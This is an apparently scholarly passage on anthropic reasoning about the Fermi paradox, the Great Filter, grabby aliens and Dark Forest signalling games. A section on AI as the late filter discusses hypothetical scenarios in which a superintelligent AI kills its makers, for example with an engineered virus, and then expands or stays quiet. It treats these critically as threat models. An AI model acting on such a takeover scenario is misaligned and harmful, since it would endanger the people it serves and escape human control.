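Carter had considered whether astrophysical or geological processes set when oxygen became plentiful. If they did, the window for animals opened only about a billion years ago and is now about half over, which would leave room for one or two hard steps, or none. He thought it more plausible that living things controlled the rise of oxygen, in which case that rise could itself depend on a hard step. Mills and colleagues show that humans could have arrived late without improbable steps, though they do not claim to have refuted Carter's model.

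### Evolution as a limit on computing power

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that "observation selection effects do not cripple the evolutionary argument". SIA supports the argument strongly. Support from SSA is mixed, perhaps moderate, because the evidence counts against many specific ways in which intelligence might be hard to evolve. They accept that, without SIA, the data are still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

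They are more doubtful about rerunning evolution on a computer. They estimate that all the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons, and imagine simulating a billion years of them in one year. A simple model that uses 1,000 operations per second for each neuron would need 10³⁷ operations per second. With cruder or more detailed models, their estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶, and they thought that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

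Some forecasts, such as Ajeya Cotra's based on "biological anchors", have used such estimates as an upper bound on the computing power that AI would need. The requirement should be lower, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence and much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

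The selection effect also weakens the bound. If evolution produces intelligence on only one in a million planets where nervous systems evolve, engineers might have to repeat the simulation a million times, which would raise the bound by six orders of magnitude. Luck at earlier stages, such as the origin of life, would not matter, because the simulation would start after them.

### What working AI systems have settled

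By late 2026, AI systems can do professional software engineering and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Engineers trained them without rerunning evolution, using many orders of magnitude less computation than even the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range. This is far better evidence that AI is feasible than the fossil record. For abilities that AI systems still lack, test results and the rate of improvement are also a better guide.

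This success is weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Neural networks are trained through many small improvements, so their success counts against the idea that such improvements cannot lead to intelligence. But AI systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which our ancestors did not have, and their designers deliberately selected for intelligence. Engineers also started with computers, so their success is not evidence of how often life, complex cells or animals arise. Even if one of those arose on only one planet in a trillion, engineers on that planet would find AI no harder to build.

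So the evolutionary evidence now bears mainly on how common intelligence is elsewhere. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture that technological societies are rare because two steps are especially hard, the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language. In each case, they argue, a code and the means of interpreting it had to develop together, since neither is much use without the other. Language models do not refute this conjecture, because they learned languages that people had already invented.

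### What life's early start shows

The origin of life has attracted the most statistical work, because life seems to have begun soon after Earth became habitable. Earth had liquid water by about 4.4 billion years ago. According to *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025), the oldest undisputed microfossils are nearly 3.5 billion years old, and disputed chemical traces of life are 4.1 billion years old. A recent genetic study puts the last common ancestor of all living things at about 4.2 billion years ago. That ancestor already had a metabolism like that of modern microbes, so life must have begun earlier.

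In *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis*, Lineweaver and Davis defend their earlier conclusion, drawn from how soon life appeared on Earth, that with 95% confidence life arises on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. One objection is that intelligence may need billions of years to evolve, in which case observers exist only on planets where life began early. Flambaum had argued, in a comment on their original paper, that if intelligence required about ten crucial steps after life began, we should expect life to have started quickly however improbable it is. Lineweaver and Davis agreed that their argument would fail if observers could exist only where life began quickly, but replied that life only had to begin long ago, not quickly.

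The 13% figure also depended on a hidden prior, for which Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, and Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, criticized it. Lineweaver and Davis had in effect treated every probability of life between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. That prior already implies a 99% chance that the probability is above 1%.

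Spiegel and Turner separated the evidence from the prior. If life arises easily, an early start is almost certain. If life is very rare, it could have started at any time that left long enough for us to evolve. The likelihood ratio in favour of easy life is therefore roughly the time available for life to begin divided by the time within which it began. If it began within 0.2 billion years out of an available 3 billion, the ratio is 15. If it took up to 0.8 billion years out of 0.9 billion, the ratio is only 1.1, which is almost no evidence that life arises easily.

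Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated the time that intelligence takes to evolve as unknown too. If life and intelligence are both improbable, life's start is more likely to fall early in the window, because intelligence still has to fit in afterwards. The chance that life appears within a short time t is then about 2t/T instead of t/T. The likelihood ratio for easy life is therefore at least

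T / 2t

Kipping took T to be 5.3 billion years, which gives a ratio of 2.8 for the microfossils and 8.7 for the disputed chemical traces. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses the new date for the common ancestor, which makes t about 0.2 billion years and the ratio 13. Kipping calls this strong evidence, but notes that the date may turn out to be wrong and that Earth-like conditions may themselves be rare.

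However, Kipping's model includes only one step after the origin of life. If more hard steps had to follow, an early start would be less surprising, as Flambaum argued. With n hard steps in total, the 2 in the formula becomes n. Five steps would reduce the ratio from 13 to about 5.

Brewer and colleagues show that Brewer's 2008 formula and a simplified version of Kipping's are both correct. Brewer's takes the present date as given and uses only life's early start as evidence, whereas Kipping's also counts the present date as evidence. Brewer and colleagues add a factor for the existence of observers. As with Alice in her cell, this factor counts only against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers anywhere.

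None of these formulas rules out very rare life, because once life is rare enough, making it rarer no longer makes its early start on Earth less likely. The prior therefore still matters a great deal. Someone who starts at odds of 1,000:1 against easy life is still at about 77:1 against it after applying Kipping's ratio of 13. Spiegel and Turner argue that a second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence than any date from Earth, because we had to find life on our own planet but not anywhere else.

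## What the silence of the sky says about dangers ahead

Astronomers have found no sign of another civilization. This is evidence about how often life and intelligence arise, and perhaps about our future. The reason could be that hardly any planets produce a civilization like ours, or that hardly any such civilizations advance much further.

### A product of small probabilities

In 1950 Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos about extraterrestrials, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so even if only one in a million produced a civilization, there would have been 100,000 of them. They would have had ample time to spread, since a probe moving at 1% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Yet nobody has detected alien signals, probes or engineering. One survey of 100,000 galaxies found none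 in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this apparent emptiness and the huge number of places where civilizations could have begun.

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) restated the puzzle in terms of probabilities. Lifeless matter has to pass through many steps to become a civilization that spreads across space, including the first reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, animals, tool-using intelligence and finally the settlement of other stars. The chance of completing the sequence is the product of the chances of completing each step. Since nobody near us seems to have completed it, the product must be extremely small. Hanson called whatever makes it so small the Great Filter, and asked how much of it we have already passed.

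Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, reduces the sequence to two stages, reaching humanity's present level and expanding from there:

expanding civilizations = stars × chance of reaching our stage × chance of expanding from it

If the galaxy has 10¹¹ stars and we expect no more than about one expanding civilization, the two chances must multiply to 10⁻¹¹ or less. So if one is high, the other must be low.

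| Chance that a star produces a civilization at our stage | Such civilizations in the galaxy | Highest chance that each one expands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10¹¹ | 1 | no limit |
| 1 in 10⁸ | 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10⁵ | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

In the first row the filter is early. We have already been extraordinarily lucky to get past it, and the silence of the sky is no sign of danger ahead. In the last row most civilizations like ours die out or otherwise fail to spread through space, and we have no obvious reason to think we are an exception. This is why Hanson thinks evidence of extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news. Fossils from a second, independent origin of life would remove one of the main candidates for an early filter, the difficulty of life getting started.

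A late filter need not be a catastrophe, since civilizations might find interstellar travel impossible, prefer to stay at home, or hide. But whatever it is, it has to be extremely reliable. If a million civilizations reached our stage and 99% of them destroyed themselves, 10,000 would be left to fill the galaxy. Wars that destroyed 90% of civilizations would therefore explain almost none of the silence, even though a risk that high would be a terrible danger to us. An early filter would remove one reason for expecting the worst, but we could still face a 90% risk of extinction this century.

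Without anthropic reasoning, the silence should make us only a little more pessimistic. Suppose that before looking at the sky you give 40% to an early filter, 2% to a late one and 58% to no filter. With no filter, the sky should be full of activity, so the silence rules that possibility out. The other two stay in the ratio 40:2, so the probability of a late filter rises from 2% to about 5%. As Xu points out, the increase cannot be large if an early filter was reasonably probable to begin with.

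### More civilizations at our stage

*SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) argues that SIA changes this completely. Suppose two worlds each produce one expanding civilization. In the first, 10 civilizations reach our stage and 1 in 10 expands. In the second, 10,000 reach our stage and 1 in 10,000 expands. The sky looks equally empty in both, so the silence does not favour either. But the second world contains 1,000 times as many civilizations in our position, so SIA favours it by 1,000:1.

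If the two worlds were equally likely beforehand, our chance of expanding was about 5%, the average of 1 in 10 in one world and 1 in 10,000 in the other. After the update, it is about 1 in 5,000. The size of the shift depends only on how many civilizations reach our stage in each world. If the number of expanding civilizations is fixed, a world with a late filter ten times as strong has ten times as many civilizations like ours, so SIA multiplies the odds of that world by ten.

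Hanson had earlier used SIA to reject the doomsday argument, but Grace's version persuaded him that SIA led to doom after all. *Very Bad News* explains her diagram of three worlds with three planets each. In one world the filter comes before life, in another before intelligence, and in the third before the settlement of space. Intelligence evolves on one planet in each of the first two worlds and on all three planets in the third. Three of the five intelligent species therefore live in the world with the late filter. Hanson said he had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk and was much keener to improve refuges.

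SIA cancels one doomsday argument and creates another. Learning your birth rank undoes SIA's preference for the larger world, since only one human has that rank however long the future is. But learning that our civilization is at its current stage leaves the preference in place, because Grace's two worlds contain different numbers of civilizations at that stage. In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace describes these as two ways possible worlds can vary. Varying the number of people in other situations gives the ordinary doomsday argument, which SIA cancels, while varying the number in your own situation gives an effect that SIA strengthens.

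Rejecting SIA does not necessarily avoid the conclusion. Unless the universe is enormous, Neal's rule gives the same 1,000:1, because someone with exactly your memories is 1,000 times more likely to exist in the second world. Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. Suppose the one expanding civilization eventually contains a billion times as many people as a civilization at our stage. If its people belong to your reference class, people at our stage make up about 1 in 100 million of that class in the first world and 1 in 100,000 in the second.

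| Rule | Odds for the world with the late filter |
|---|---|
| SIA | 1,000:1 |
| Neal's rule, unless the universe is enormous | 1,000:1 |
| SSA, counting the people of expanding civilizations | about 1,000:1 |
| SSA, counting only civilizations at our stage | 1:1 |

In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of her thesis, Grace argues for the general conclusion that we should expect larger filters ahead if we think any of these principles is probably right. The reference class in the last row of the table is an exception, which matters because SSA does not rule it out. Grace acknowledges that SSA affects only the filters between stages that the reference class at least partly includes.

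The shift can overwhelm almost any other evidence. According to the thesis, which Xu quotes, someone who gave a one-in-a-billion chance to half of the filter lying ahead could end up fairly confident that it does. Suppose the whole filter is 22 orders of magnitude, or about one success among all the stars in the observable universe. If 11 of them lie ahead of us instead of one, 10¹⁰ times as many civilizations reach our stage, which turns odds of a billion to one against into 10:1 in favour.

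Olson and Ord give an example, which Xu also quotes, of how strange this reasoning can be. You hear two equally convincing lectures, one arguing that civilizations can spread at no more than 10% of the speed of light and the other that they can reach 90%. Under SIA, you should be 99.9% sure of the lower speed, because slow expansion leaves room for about 1,000 times as many civilizations to reach our stage. You would be settling an engineering question by counting observers, as the presumptuous philosopher did with a question in physics. The result implies slower expansion but no greater danger.

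Anyone who rejects the philosopher's reasoning can reject Grace's use of SIA on the same grounds. That is harder for people who adopted SIA to escape the doomsday argument. Xu, however, argues that SIA reverses the conclusion once we allow for simulated observers.

### How surprising an empty galaxy is

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, questioned whether the silence needs a special explanation at all. People usually estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, N, with an equation devised by the astronomer Frank Drake:

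N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets on which life arises, the fraction of those on which intelligence evolves, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they remain detectable. People usually put in a single best guess for each factor, which treats all seven as if we knew them exactly.

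A toy example shows how misleading it is to multiply best guesses. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations, but a few very crowded galaxies account for much of it, and half the draws give an expected number below about nine.

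Sandberg and colleagues then did the same for the real equation. Published estimates of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million. When they mixed the values that different researchers had given for each factor, the average N was 53 million, but there was a 30% chance that N was below 1, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 10%.

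Their own estimates made it even more likely that we are alone in the galaxy, mainly because so little is known about how life begins. They centred the rate on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. On these assumptions, before taking the silence into account, there is a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic published value, the chances are 41% and 32%.

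How far the silence raises these figures depends on what we think it rules out.

| What the silence shows | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% |
| None of 1,000 stars has a civilization | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization lies within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilization uses most of a surveyed galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% |
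| No civilization has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio searches barely change the probabilities because they have covered so little of the galaxy. The absence of alien settlers is much stronger evidence, provided that at least some civilizations would have spread if they could.

The silence of the sky mostly changes our estimate of the factor we know least about, how often life arises. In these calculations, it lowers the median estimate of that rate by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, but the median estimate of how long a civilization lasts by at most a factor of two. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that pessimism about humanity's survival based on the Fermi paradox is unfounded.

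The early start of life on Earth weakens this reply somewhat. If Kipping's likelihood ratio of 13 in favour of life starting easily is right, the 38% probability of an empty universe falls to roughly 5%. That is still high enough to make an empty universe unsurprising, and the absence of settlers then raises the probability again.

A more serious limitation is that the conclusion depends on how uncertain we are about the later steps. Sandberg and colleagues assume that at least 1% of intelligent species become detectable and stay detectable for at least a century. They acknowledge that the result could change if the 1% figure were radically uncertain, or if we could narrow the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Someone who already suspects that some technology stops all but one civilization in a billion would learn more from the silence.

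The reply also doesn't answer Grace's argument, because the reply depends on giving substantial probability to worlds where life is so rare that we are alone, and SIA penalizes those worlds most heavily. The reply does show that pessimism requires either an anthropic rule of this kind or a prior suspicion of a nearly perfect late filter.

### AI as the late filter

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes AI as a candidate for such a filter. Garrett argues that AI improves much faster than the ability to live on other planets, because space travel is limited by energy and materials. Garrett therefore expects a civilization to develop dangerous AI while all its members still live on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control over weapons and start a nuclear war by accident. Later, a superintelligent AI might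 decide that its makers were a nuisance and kill them, for example with an engineered virus. A civilization settled on several planets could survive a disaster on one of them and learn from it.

On this view, technical civilizations last only 100 to 200 years. Garrett combines this lifetime, L, with optimistic values for the other factors in Drake's equation, which give N = 0.01 × L. The galaxy would then contain about one or two such civilizations at any time, so few that current radio searches could easily miss them.

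This makes the silence compatible with short lifetimes, but not evidence for them. Garrett takes the lifetime from the scenario, not from observations, and the silence would be just as unsurprising if civilizations lasted a million years and life were very rare. The argument also explains radio silence much better than it explains the absence of settlers. Garrett's figures imply that a new civilization appears in the galaxy about once a century, or about 100 million over 10 billion years. AI would have had to prevent every one of them from spreading.

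To explain the silence of the sky, an AI disaster would also have to stop the AI itself from spreading. Grace pointed out in 2010 that an AI which destroyed its makers and then expanded would be visible, just as any other expanding civilization would be, so it would not act as a filter. Garrett grants that machines would be well suited to interstellar travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. This explanation therefore requires that the disaster usually destroys the machines too, as a nuclear war might.

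Grace's objection makes the silence evidence against AI takeovers of this kind only if many civilizations reached the point where one could happen. Suppose you think a civilization at our stage has a 10% chance of losing control to an AI that goes on to settle the galaxy. If a million civilizations in our galaxy had reached our stage, a 10% risk would make it practically certain that at least one had been taken over, so your estimate must be far too high. If we are the first, the sky would be silent whatever the risk, and your estimate should stay at 10%. People who think that early filters explain the silence therefore can't treat it as evidence that the risk from AI is low.

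SIA makes the difference much larger. In the world it favours in Grace's example, only 1 civilization in 10,000 leads to any expansion, whether by its original members or by machines that replaced them. So SIA lowers the probability of both an expanding AI takeover and a flourishing future. A reply to Grace's summary of her thesis concludes that we should worry less about AI, relative to other existential risks, than we otherwise would. This is right for AI that expands, but it does not apply to AI that starts a nuclear war, or that destroys its makers and then stops working.

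### Machines that stay quiet or stay at home

Several 2026 papers propose that advanced machines would not be conspicuous, which would weaken Grace's objection. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) cites the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argues that civilizations will increasingly leave major decisions to AI, and that a rational AI might see no point in settling the galaxy if the main motives are prestige and romance.

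Ivliev thinks a rational AI would expand after all, to preserve life and knowledge and to guard against disaster at home. Expansion would also take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. A civilization launching one probe a year could reach each of the 10,000 or so nearest target systems with launches spread over 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. Ivliev expects such expansion to be slow, controlled and hard to see, without enclosing stars in machinery or building an empire.

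Popov's proposal works only if every AI reaches the same conclusion. If 100 million civilizations have existed, a single exception with an ordinary interest in exploring would be enough to settle the galaxy. Ivliev avoids this problem by placing the filter earlier. In that account, no old, stable civilization within reach of us ever built a self-sustaining, AI-run industry in space. If one had, its probes would probably be here.

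But this inference requires us to know that no probes are here, and we could easily overlook a dormant 10-kilogram object somewhere in the solar system. The quieter we expect machines to be, the less we can infer from their apparent absence about how many civilizations failed before building them or how often AI replaces its makers.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests a slower filter, in which intelligent species stop having enough children to replace themselves. Global fertility fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. If it settles at 1.35, Dougan calculates that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and fall to 10 million by about 2550 and 10,000 by about 3000. At South Korea's rate, which Dougan puts at 0.6, the population would reach 10,000 by 2434. Any species that controls disease and reproduction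 might decline in the same way.

This explanation depends on extending a recent trend for centuries. Groups that continued to have large families would make up a growing share of the population, and the decline would have to overcome them in almost every species to explain the silence. Dougan also has to explain why machines do not carry on alone, and proposes that they never become conscious, remain tools, and stop working when their makers die out. Dougan treats the silence as evidence for this, arguing that conscious machines would be colonizing the universe. However, a machine could presumably build and launch probes without being conscious. And if we are the first civilization in the galaxy to come close to building such machines, their absence elsewhere is no evidence about what ours will do.

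### Grabby aliens

In the arguments so far, an empty sky is a sign that expanding civilizations are rare or absent. But in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue that such civilizations may already control nearly half of the universe.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" starts from a different puzzle: why we are here so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long. If evolving a civilization takes n hard steps, the chance of completing them rises as the nth power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Most civilizations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Unless there are very few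 hard steps or long-lived planets are unsuitable, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today.

Their explanation is that civilizations like ours have a deadline for appearing. Some civilizations are "grabby", meaning that they expand at high speed, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilizations like ours from appearing there. Once they have filled the universe, no new ones can arise. We look early compared with all the civilizations that could have evolved if the universe stayed empty, but not compared with those that arise before the deadline.

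The model has three unknowns, each of which the team estimates from something we can observe.

- **The number of hard steps** comes from the history of life on Earth. They use six as a middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
- **How often grabby civilizations appear** comes from the present date. If our descendants might become grabby fairly soon, our date is roughly a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin.
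- **The speed of expansion** comes from the fact that we don't see any. If they spread slowly, their regions should look enormous in our sky, many of them larger than the full moon.

The last estimate itself relies on an observation selection effect. A civilization that expands at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its first light does. It has therefore already reached almost every place from which it could be seen, and no civilization like ours can arise in those places. Observers at our stage would usually see an empty sky even if the universe contained many such civilizations. Because we see none, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

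With these values, grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet a grabby civilization in 200 million to 2 billion years. The emptiness around us is then local and temporary, and is weak evidence about whether civilizations usually survive.

The model also suggests that civilizations which never expand are rare, unless our own chances of expanding are poor. We should expect even one other quiet civilization to have existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 of them for every grabby one. For us to expect one that is active now, assuming that they last a million years, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million. If we are typical, those ratios are also the odds against our becoming grabby. So anyone who expects to pick up a signal from our galaxy soon should think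 humanity has little chance of settling it. Hanson and colleagues note that SIA favours larger ratios, as in Grace's argument.

### How the answer changes with the rule

Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* and calculated the results under each anthropic rule. Cook started with three sets of prior probabilities, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic about how easily civilizations arise. Cook then updated mainly on the facts that we arose about 4.5 billion years into a habitable period of about 5.5 billion years and that we see no grabby civilizations.

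| Prior | Alone in the observable universe under SIA | Under SSA, counting only civilizations that have not expanded | Under SSA, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | less than 0.1% | 64% | 68% |
| Middle | less than 0.1% | 85% | 89% |
| Pessimistic | less than 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

Given the same data, SIA implies that there will almost certainly be many grabby civilizations in the part of the universe our descendants could reach, while SSA with the middle prior gives about an 85% probability that there will be none. The choice between SIA and SSA affects the result far more than the choice of prior.

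The SSA result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who in Cook's view implicitly used SSA with the narrower reference class. Both analyses favour hypotheses that make our early arrival typical. But Cook finds that a deadline makes it less typical than the simpler hypothesis that planets around long-lived stars cannot support advanced life. Suppose the universe became habitable after 5 billion years and grabby civilizations fill it after 20 billion. Life on a long-lived planet could then have 15 billion years to evolve, about three times as long as on Earth. With six hard steps, that planet would still be about 700 times as likely as Earth to produce a civilization, so we would remain unusual.

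Cook's answer therefore depends heavily on whether small, dim stars can have inhabited planets. If we knew that they could, SSA would also favour grabby civilizations in our future. Hanson and colleagues doubt that we can rule such planets out, since most arguments against them assume that advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Life on worlds covered by ocean, for example, might avoid many of the problems that small stars cause. Better telescopes could partly settle this question, unlike most disputes in anthropic reasoning.

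Grace's late filter also appears in Cook's simulations under SIA. In one of the simulated worlds that best fit the evidence, about 7,000 grabby civilizations appear in a volume the size of the observable universe, but only 2.5% of civilizations like ours ever become grabby. SIA pushes this percentage down because each grabby civilization leaves less room for observers like us. The percentage would probably have been even lower if Cook's prior had not excluded values below 1%.

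Cook's definition of a grabby civilization includes an AI that destroys its makers and then expands, so if the chance that we give rise to a grabby civilization is low, the chances of that catastrophe and of human expansion are both low. If we went extinct without leaving an expanding AI behind, then under SIA other civilizations would eventually settle most of the space that our descendants might have reached, while under SSA it would probably stay empty.

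## When silence is a choice: signalling games between civilisations

The arguments about the empty sky assume that we would probably see or hear some nearby civilizations if they existed. But a civilization that feared attack might keep quiet on purpose. How much we can learn from its silence depends on what it would have done in other circumstances and why. Signalling games address this kind of question.

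### Types, messages and beliefs

In a signalling game, a sender knows something that the receiver does not, called the sender's type, and chooses a message. The receiver sees the message, forms a belief about the sender's type, and acts on that belief. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and the receiver's beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from how each type of sender behaves.

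Suppose restaurants may display a hygiene certificate but don't have to, and half of all kitchens are clean enough to earn one. You see a restaurant with no certificate in the window. If every clean restaurant displays its certificate, this kitchen must be dirty. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types send different messages. If certificates cost more than the extra customers are worth, no restaurant displays one, and the chance that this kitchen is clean is still 50%. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types send the same message. There are also intermediate cases, such as when 80% of clean restaurants display a certificate and a restaurant without one has a 1 in 6 chance of being clean.

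Under pooling, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the catch from the coarse fishing net, but for a different reason. The net misses small fish whatever anyone intends to do with the catch, whereas the sender in a signalling game withholds evidence, perhaps because of what the receiver would do with it. Bayes' rule still applies, but to work out how probable silence is, we need to know the sender's motives as well as the physics. The same is true when an AI developer decides which test results to publish.

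### How complete the hiding must be

If every civilization hides, the sky is silent whether the galaxy contains none or thousands, so the silence is no evidence for a late filter. In the earlier example, the silence raised the probability of a late filter from 2% to about 5% by ruling out a galaxy with no filter. If all civilizations hide, the silence can't rule out that galaxy, and the probability stays at 2%.

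The hiding has to be almost perfect, however. Suppose each of our neighbours decides independently whether to hide.

| Number of neighbours | All silent if each hides with probability 90% | If 99% | If 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically never | 0.004% | 37% |

For a million civilizations to have an even chance of all staying silent, each could have at most about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of giving itself away.

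The table would be misleading if civilizations all hid for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some danger, known to everyone, keeps the whole galaxy quiet. The probability of silence is then at least 5% however many neighbours we have, so silence can reduce the odds of a crowded galaxy by a factor of 20 at most. This limit matters a great deal to someone who was almost certain the galaxy is crowded, but hardly at all in the late-filter example, where the probability still rises to about 4.5%.

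What the silence means for us also depends on whether the danger is real. If civilizations are quiet only because they are cautious, their silence doesn't suggest that we are in danger. But if attackers destroy every civilization that becomes visible, those attackers are a late filter.

### The Dark Forest

The best-known argument that everyone would hide comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares civilizations to armed hunters creeping through a dark forest. A hunter who finds another cannot tell whether he is dangerous, so he shoots. The argument starts from two axioms: survival is a civilization's first need, and civilizations keep growing although the amount of matter in the universe is fixed. Neither of two civilizations can be sure what the other intends, or what intentions the other attributes to it. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion. A weak civilization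 might also overtake a strong one in the time a message takes to travel between stars. On these assumptions, it is safest to destroy any civilization you discover and to avoid being discovered.

A simple signalling game shows what this argument needs. Suppose contact would bring a civilization a gain *g*, an attack would cost it *L*, and a listener who hears its message attacks with probability *s*. It should stay silent if

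s > g / (g + L)

If destruction is 1,000 times as bad as contact is good, a civilization should stay silent whenever the chance of attack is above about 1 in 1,000. All vulnerable civilizations would then pool on silence. However, a civilization that nobody could harm would have no reason to join them, and its messages would separate it from the rest. Lane replies in *Self-Preservation and Information* that no civilization could be sure it was safe, because technology has no known limit and a stronger rival might always be within range. Silence would be universal only if even the most powerful civilizations took this worry seriously or had no interest in talking.

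The silence could also last without any attackers. If nobody ever transmits, nobody learns how listeners would respond, so civilisations that wrongly fear attack would never find out they are wrong.

In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) reconstructs the novel's argument formally, with computer-checked proofs, and finds that the two axioms are not enough. Civilizations that put survival first and compete for limited matter could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, enforce treaties, defend themselves easily, or communicate often enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Ou therefore adds conditions that rule these out. One is that friendly and hostile civilizations can send identical messages, so a declaration of peace leaves the receiver's beliefs unchanged. Ou assumes this pooling instead of deriving it from what each type would gain by sending a different message.

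With these conditions in place, the case for silence is much stronger than the case for attack. Hiding is better whenever

(increase in chance of detection) × (increase in risk of extinction if detected) × (loss from extinction) > benefits of contact + cost of hiding

Suppose broadcasting makes detection 1 percentage point more likely, and detection adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction. Hiding is then better if the harm of extinction is more than 100,000 times the expected benefit of broadcasting. Someone who cares enough about avoiding extinction will choose silence even if hostile civilisations are rare.

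Rao (2016), in *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest*, reaches an even firmer conclusion, that a species should never broadcast if nothing is worse than annihilation. The model treats annihilation as infinitely bad and assumes that a silent species is never discovered. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, because no finite benefit can outweigh an infinite loss. But silence surely carries some risk too, and including it would put an infinite loss on both sides and make the comparison much less clear.

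### How often to transmit

Civilizations might also keep quiet because broadcasting is expensive. In *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, de Vladar (2012) begins with civilizations that have nothing to fear from each other. Each would like to receive a signal, but sending one costs money and brings no direct benefit, so all listen and none transmits, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If a two-way conversation is valuable enough, there is a second equilibrium in which everyone broadcasts, but even then friendly civilizations could all remain silent.

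The full model adds belligerent civilizations. Payoffs are scaled so that detecting a signal is worth 1. On this scale, a two-way exchange is worth *ρ*, broadcasting lowers a civilization's payoff by *c*, and being exploited lowers it by *e*.

| | They only listen and are friendly | They only listen and are belligerent | They broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| We only listen | 0 | 0 | 1 + c |
| We also broadcast | −c | −c − e | ρ |

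We don't know what share of civilizations are belligerent or what share broadcast, so the model treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for both. It then looks for the frequency of broadcasting at which our average payoff would be the same whether or not conditions turned out to favour broadcasting. If exploitation would be very costly, this is approximately

frequency = 2(c + 1) / e

For illustration, de Vladar values c + 1 at between 0.1 and 1 billion euros and exploitation, *e*, at about 10 trillion, ten times one estimate of the cost of the Iraq War. On these values, we should transmit to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the civilizations we might reach. In a survey of a million stars, that means 10 to 100 targets if every star has a civilization, and perhaps a couple on more realistic assumptions. But 10 trillion is only about a tenth of annual world output. If the danger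 is extinction, *e* should be far larger, and we should transmit far less often.

The model also implies that we should never broadcast if the reward for a conversation is more than a sixth of the loss from exploitation. This is odd, because a larger reward makes us broadcast less. De Vladar's explanation is that we would gain enough from other civilizations' broadcasts, but the result seems to come from the rule for choosing the frequency. On average, half of the other civilizations broadcast and half of those that only listen are belligerent. If we wanted the highest average payoff in the table, we should therefore broadcast to everyone if ρ is greater than 1 + 2c + e/2, and otherwise to no one. A larger reward would then favour broadcasting.

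This model has types and messages, but it is not quite a signalling game. The listener draws no conclusion about the sender from the message, and the model doesn't cover how a friendly civilization could show that it is friendly.

### The trap of mutual fear

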